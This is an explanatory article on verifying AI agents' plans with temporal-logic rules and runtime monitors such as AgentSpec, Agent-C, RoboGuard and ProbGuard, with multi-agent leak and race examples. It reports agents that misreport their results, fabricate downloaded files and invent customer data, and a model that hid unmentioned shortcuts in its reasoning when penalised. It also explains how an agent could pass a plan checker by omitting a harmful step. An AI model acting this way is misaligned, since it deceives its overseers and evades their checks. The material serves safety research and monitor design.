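Comparing predictions with results exposes errors only in facts the action model contains. If the model omits the nightly billing job, the executor has no prediction about that job to check, and the archive moves exactly as predicted.

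### When the agent writes a new plan

A replacement plan needs its own check, even if it only drops steps. The plan "copy the backups, verify the copy, delete the originals" satisfies the rule ¬d W v, which forbids any deletion before a verification. If the agent skips the verification to save time, the shorter plan violates the rule.

The new check also has to account for what has already happened. If the agent verified a copy under the old plan, a new plan can begin with the deletion. But if another program has since overwritten the copy, the verification is out of date, and a formula that only records that the copy was verified will still allow the deletion.

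The strictest solution is an executor that runs only approved steps and requires a new plan for anything else, so every unexpected error message interrupts the work. A runtime monitor is more flexible because it allows any action that obeys the requirements, even one outside the plan. The right choice depends on why the principal approved the plan. A monitor that protects the backups may be enough if the administrator approved the plan because it kept them. But if the administrator approved it after thinking through the effects of those particular steps, an unplanned step can cause harm that no written requirement covers.

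### When the written plan leaves things out

Oota and colleagues found that agents often fail to carry out the plans they declare. An agent can depart from a plan for innocent reasons, such as finding a better route. It's more worrying when an agent does something that its declared plan left out.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

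The same thing could happen with a plan checker. If developers reward an agent whenever its written plan passes, the agent can earn the reward by giving up the harmful step or by leaving it out of the plan and taking it anyway. The checker passes both plans, so developers who want to use its verdict in training would also have to compare the plan with the trace of what the agent did.

A model can also plan without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Planning a few words ahead is very far from concealing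 a forty-step plan, but a person who reads only the text can't assume that it contains everything the model has planned.

### Agents that misreport what they did

The agent's report at the end of a task can be unreliable too. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle that made honest completion impossible. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie. The researchers looked for "upward deception", where the final report gives the impression of success but the trace shows a failure. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

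| Obstacle | What the agent did without telling the user | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | Answered anyway | 63% |
| The file lacks the information | Answered anyway | 76% |
| The agent cannot open the file, but a similar one is nearby | Answered from the other file | 54% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Left out the failed download | 72% |
| The file does not exist online | Left out the failed download | 61% |

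In the last two kinds of task, the agents sometimes went further, writing a file themselves and presenting it as the download. They did this in 22% of runs where they had no download tool and 45% of runs where the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues didn't count cases in which the agent hinted anywhere, even inside the file, that the contents were synthetic.

Small changes to the instructions greatly reduced misreporting. For three models that often misreported, telling them not to guess and to report any problem reduced the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice letter, reduced it from 88–95% to 48–73%. Companies often require fixed formats so that other software can read the output, so these formats should include a "could not complete" option.

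These models date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-5, also graded the reports. GPT-5 always reported that a nonexistent file was missing, but it hid its failure to open a file in 63% of tasks.

A monitor should take facts from the agent's tools, not from the agent's own statements. Suppose the verification tool on the server crashes and the agent writes "copy verified". If the monitor accepts that sentence as proof of v in the backup rule, it will allow the deletion. It should accept v only when the tool has returned a match.

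### Blocking an action

A runtime monitor examines proposed actions, so an agent can't get past it just by leaving a step out of the written plan. But the monitor has to cover every route by which the agent can act. A rule against deleting files, for example, won't reliably prevent deletions if the agent can delete files through a script that the monitor never examines.

Monitors differ in what they do about a violation. Suppose the server agent has freed 195 GB and now proposes to delete the backups.

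| Response | What happens on the server |
|---|---|
| Block the action | The deletion does not run |
| Force an alternative | The agent must produce a different action before it can continue |
| Rewrite the plan | The system substitutes a plan that keeps the backups |
| Warn early | The system intervenes before the agent proposes the deletion |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing blocking rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. On the server, the trigger could be any deletion, the condition could be that the file is the only copy, and the response could be to stop. Other possible responses are to ask the user, make the model reconsider its decision, or run a fixed substitute action.

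With these rules, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all the hazardous actions in a set of household tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested. Checking the rules took only milliseconds. But AgentSpec can enforce only the rules it has, and the results were weaker when OpenAI's older model o1 wrote them. Of the actions that o1's household rules flagged, 96% were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

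### Forcing a compliant alternative

Blocking leaves the agent to work out what to do instead. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, intervenes while the model is still generating its next action:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as which customer owns an order.
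3. A solver tests whether the trace so far, with this call added, could still be part of a run that satisfies every rule.
4. If it could, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the model receives an error message.

With open models, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the call and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial services don't provide the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C has to query their models again.

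In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera and the agent immediately tried to open the order. The rule allows this only after a lookup has identified the customer, and only if the account found owns the order. Agent-C rejected the call and steered the model towards identifying the customer first.

The solver has to allow calls that leave a rule temporarily unsatisfied. Under the read-back rule G(w → F r), every write is a violation until a read follows, so a monitor that required immediate compliance would forbid all writing. Agent-C allows the write because a read is still possible. If the agent then tries to finish without reading, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error. But the solver checks only whether a later call is logically possible, not whether it will work. Under the rule "restart the database after stopping it", Agent-C could let an agent stop a database that will never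 start again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark that He and colleagues also used for Soteria. The table gives the safe success rate without and with Agent-C.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% → 39.3% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% → 35.8% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% → 42.8% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
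| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% → 43.5% | 76.5% → 80.5% |

The small models gained the most, probably because they broke the rules far more often to begin with. Conformance was 100% in every test. As with Soteria, the design guarantees this if the rules that block actions also define violations.

On the same tasks, the open models reached only 65–86% conformance with AgentSpec, whose rules can't refer to facts such as who owns an order. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better ones. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B had a slightly higher safe success rate with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

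Agent-C's records can also show customer approval that was never given. The airline and retail policies require the customer's explicit agreement before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that notes the customer's approval in the trace. If an agent called that tool without asking the customer, the trace would look fully compliant. A button that the customer presses would be better evidence.

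### Rewriting the plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's whole proposed plan and replaces it if it is unsafe. RoboGuard starts from three general rules, which are to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific constraints in temporal logic, such as never entering a certain region. This model never receives the user's request, so the request can't cause it to drop a rule. An automaton then tests the plan against the constraints.

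RoboGuard's constraints change as the robot learns about its surroundings. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped it from driving towards them. A single check before the robot set off would not have produced this constraint.

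The main tests used prompts designed to trick the robot's planner into harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the strongest prompts from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none did with it. An attacker who could examine RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time.

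The remaining failures came from the language model that writes the constraints, not from the automaton. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate test, 12.8% of attacks succeeded when the model had to write the constraints without first reasoning through the rules, compared with 4.3% when it could reason first.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows. But their published algorithm replaces a plan that fails the test with one that has to satisfy only the safety constraints and need not finish the task. This is a sensible response to an attack. On the server, however, nobody has approved the new plan, and the administrator would want to know that it frees only 195 GB.

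### Warning before a violation

Stopping an action at the last moment can be too late. A car about to hit another may have no safe action left. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to intervene earlier by estimating how likely an agent in its current situation is to stay safe.

They describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts and count how often the agent moved from one situation to another in practice runs. For the household tasks, the estimated probability of moving from situation i to situation j is

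P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of situations that can follow i. Adding 1 means that a possible move never gets a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose situation A on the server is "the cache was smaller than predicted" and situation B is "the safe actions are used up and the goal is not met". From A, the agent either reaches B or finishes safely. From B, it either deletes the backups or stops and reports. In practice runs, the agent moved from A to B eight times out of ten, and it deleted the backups in six of the ten times it was in B. The estimates are

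- from A to B: (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%
- from B to deletion: (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 58%.

The chance of staying safe is therefore about 42% from B and 1 − 0.75 × 0.58, or about 56%, from A. The monitor intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.5 it intervenes only at B, while with θ = 0.7 it intervenes at A, before the agent has run out of safe actions. But the higher threshold also interrupts the runs that would have stayed safe.

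The driving tests show how steep the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms can be. At θ = 0.3, the monitor gave no false alarms on safe runs. Its average warning time across the seven dangerous scenarios reached 15.84 seconds, but was less than a second in three of them. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe run, so a driver could not use its warnings to distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones.

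In the household tests, the response mattered as much as the threshold.

| What happened when the monitor intervened | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| The run stopped | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| The run stopped | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| The agent received an explanation and continued | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Explaining the risk to the agent at θ = 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5. The explanation contained the rule, the current situation and the estimated risk, which presumably helped the agent find a safe way to continue.

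Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 practice runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculate that even the less demanding of two formal guarantees needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. The method assumes that the description of the current situation includes everything relevant to what happens next. If the agent is more likely to delete the backups after two failed attempts, and the description leaves out failed attempts, the estimate will be wrong however many runs there are. Someone also has to collect the practice runs in an environment where deleting the backups does no harm.

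### The verifier tax

Some evidence suggests that monitoring makes agents less useful without ensuring that they complete tasks safely when they succeed. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of the τ-bench airline and retail tasks with two small open models in *The Verifier Tax*. In one setup, the agent called its tools directly. In the others, the same model also planned each turn and then acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The table compares the direct setup with the one whose verifier had the full safety rules.

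| Model and tasks | Completed, direct | Completed safely, direct | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all of these settings. A third version, whose verifier had only general guidelines, reached a rate of 5.3% on the airline tasks with GLM-4-9B. Dantas and colleagues cite this study for the claim that agents find other unsafe routes when a safeguard blocks them.

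But the safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any setting, so the study doesn't show that blocking actions turns safe successes into failures. A rejection by itself also did little damage. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. The success rate fell to 7.7% in episodes with both.

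The study does show that this verifier failed to make the successful runs safe. In the retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, all the recorded violations involved invented data. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup got the agent into an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

The 94% figure comes from the same model and tasks for which an audit found invented data in 93.7% of episodes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier missed much of the invented data that the audit counted. That is plausible, because the verifier was the same language model as the agent and judged each action by reading text. Sah and colleagues note that it struggled to tell where an identifier came from. They recommend a programmatic check that rejects any identifier that didn't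 come from an earlier tool result. The check would also have to accept details the customer gave.

The design also let a turn's third attempt run even if the verifier had rejected all three. No real safeguard should work like this, but it hardly affected the results. It happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them all as failures would have changed only one outcome.

Verification takes extra computation. The versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the direct setup. Part of the increase came from the planning step, which the direct setup lacked, so the verifier's own share is unclear. Agent-C, which uses a solver for its checks, increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task by 44%.

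But small models don't necessarily fail after a rejection. On the same benchmark, Agent-C raised the safe success rate of Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, from 11% to 42% on the retail tasks. Soteria also raised the safe success rate in its tests. Agent-C's exact rules and database lookups probably account for much of the difference from Sah and colleagues' results, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much weaker model, limited the conversations to 15 or 30 turns, and had their own definition of a violation.

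The safe success rate can also rise without agents finishing more tasks, because a task that an agent used to complete by breaking a rule counts as a gain if the agent now completes it without breaking any. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks agents completed in total, counting those with violations, so their results don't show whether that total rose or fell.

Dantas and colleagues caution that the verifier-tax finding rests on one study and needs independent replication. A more informative experiment would keep the model, customers and rules the same and change only the monitor. For now, the evidence suggests that a monitor with precise rules can increase safe success, and that having a weak model supervise itself mostly adds overhead.

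### Plans divided among several agents

A monitor for each agent isn't enough when agents share the work. Suppose a company requires that customer data never leave it, and divides a database problem between two agents. The analysis agent may read customer records but may not send anything outside. The support agent may write to suppliers but may not open customer records. They then do the following:

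1. The analysis agent reads the records to find out which searches are slow.
2. It saves the slow searches, some of which contain customers' names, in a shared folder.
3. The support agent attaches that file to a message to the database supplier.

Both agents obeyed their limits, but customer data left the company. A monitor that examines only one agent's trace finds no violation in either. To detect the leak, the file needs a label showing that it contains customer data, and the rule about sending has to refer to the label:

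for every file f: G(send_outside(f) → ¬customer_data(f)).

The label also has to stay attached to information that is copied or summarised. This is difficult with language models, because anything in a model's prompt can influence what it writes. The cautious solution is to label everything the analysis agent writes after it has read the records, but that would also block harmless messages, such as one that only gives the number of slow searches.

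Separate checks can also fail because of timing. Suppose a company has two copies of a live database and requires at least one to be running at all times. Two agents each update one copy. Each agent checks that the other copy is running, stops its own copy, updates it and starts it again. Either plan is safe alone, but if both agents make their check before either stops its copy, both checks pass and both copies can be down at the same time.

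There are 70 ways to interleave two four-step plans, and 36 of them lead to this outcome. A third such agent would raise the total to 34,650. A model checker can cover all of these by checking the plans' combined positions, of which there are only 5³ = 125. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is often easier to prevent the problem with a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. Each agent must hold the lock from its check until its copy is running again.

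Blocking one agent's action can also disrupt another agent's plan. Suppose one agent puts a website into maintenance mode, a second updates it, and the first restores it once the second reports that it has finished. If a monitor blocks the update, the second agent has broken no rule, but the site stays down while the first agent waits. The monitor would need information showing that another plan depends on the update, or the first agent would need a time limit after which it restores the site.

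So a joint check has to cover

- facts that one plan relies on and another can change, in every order in which the steps can occur
- limits that apply to a total, such as a budget or the number of backups deleted
- routes by which data can pass from one agent to another
- work that one agent leaves for another to finish, including what happens if that agent stops.

Plans that have none of these in common can keep their separate checks, which saves most of the work when a company runs many unrelated agents. When plans interact, the monitor needs a single trace of all the agents' actions in the order they occurred. A company can arrange this for its own agents but usually not for a supplier's agent, so it has to treat that agent's actions as part of an unpredictable world, just as the airline's planner has to allow for a flight departing between two steps.
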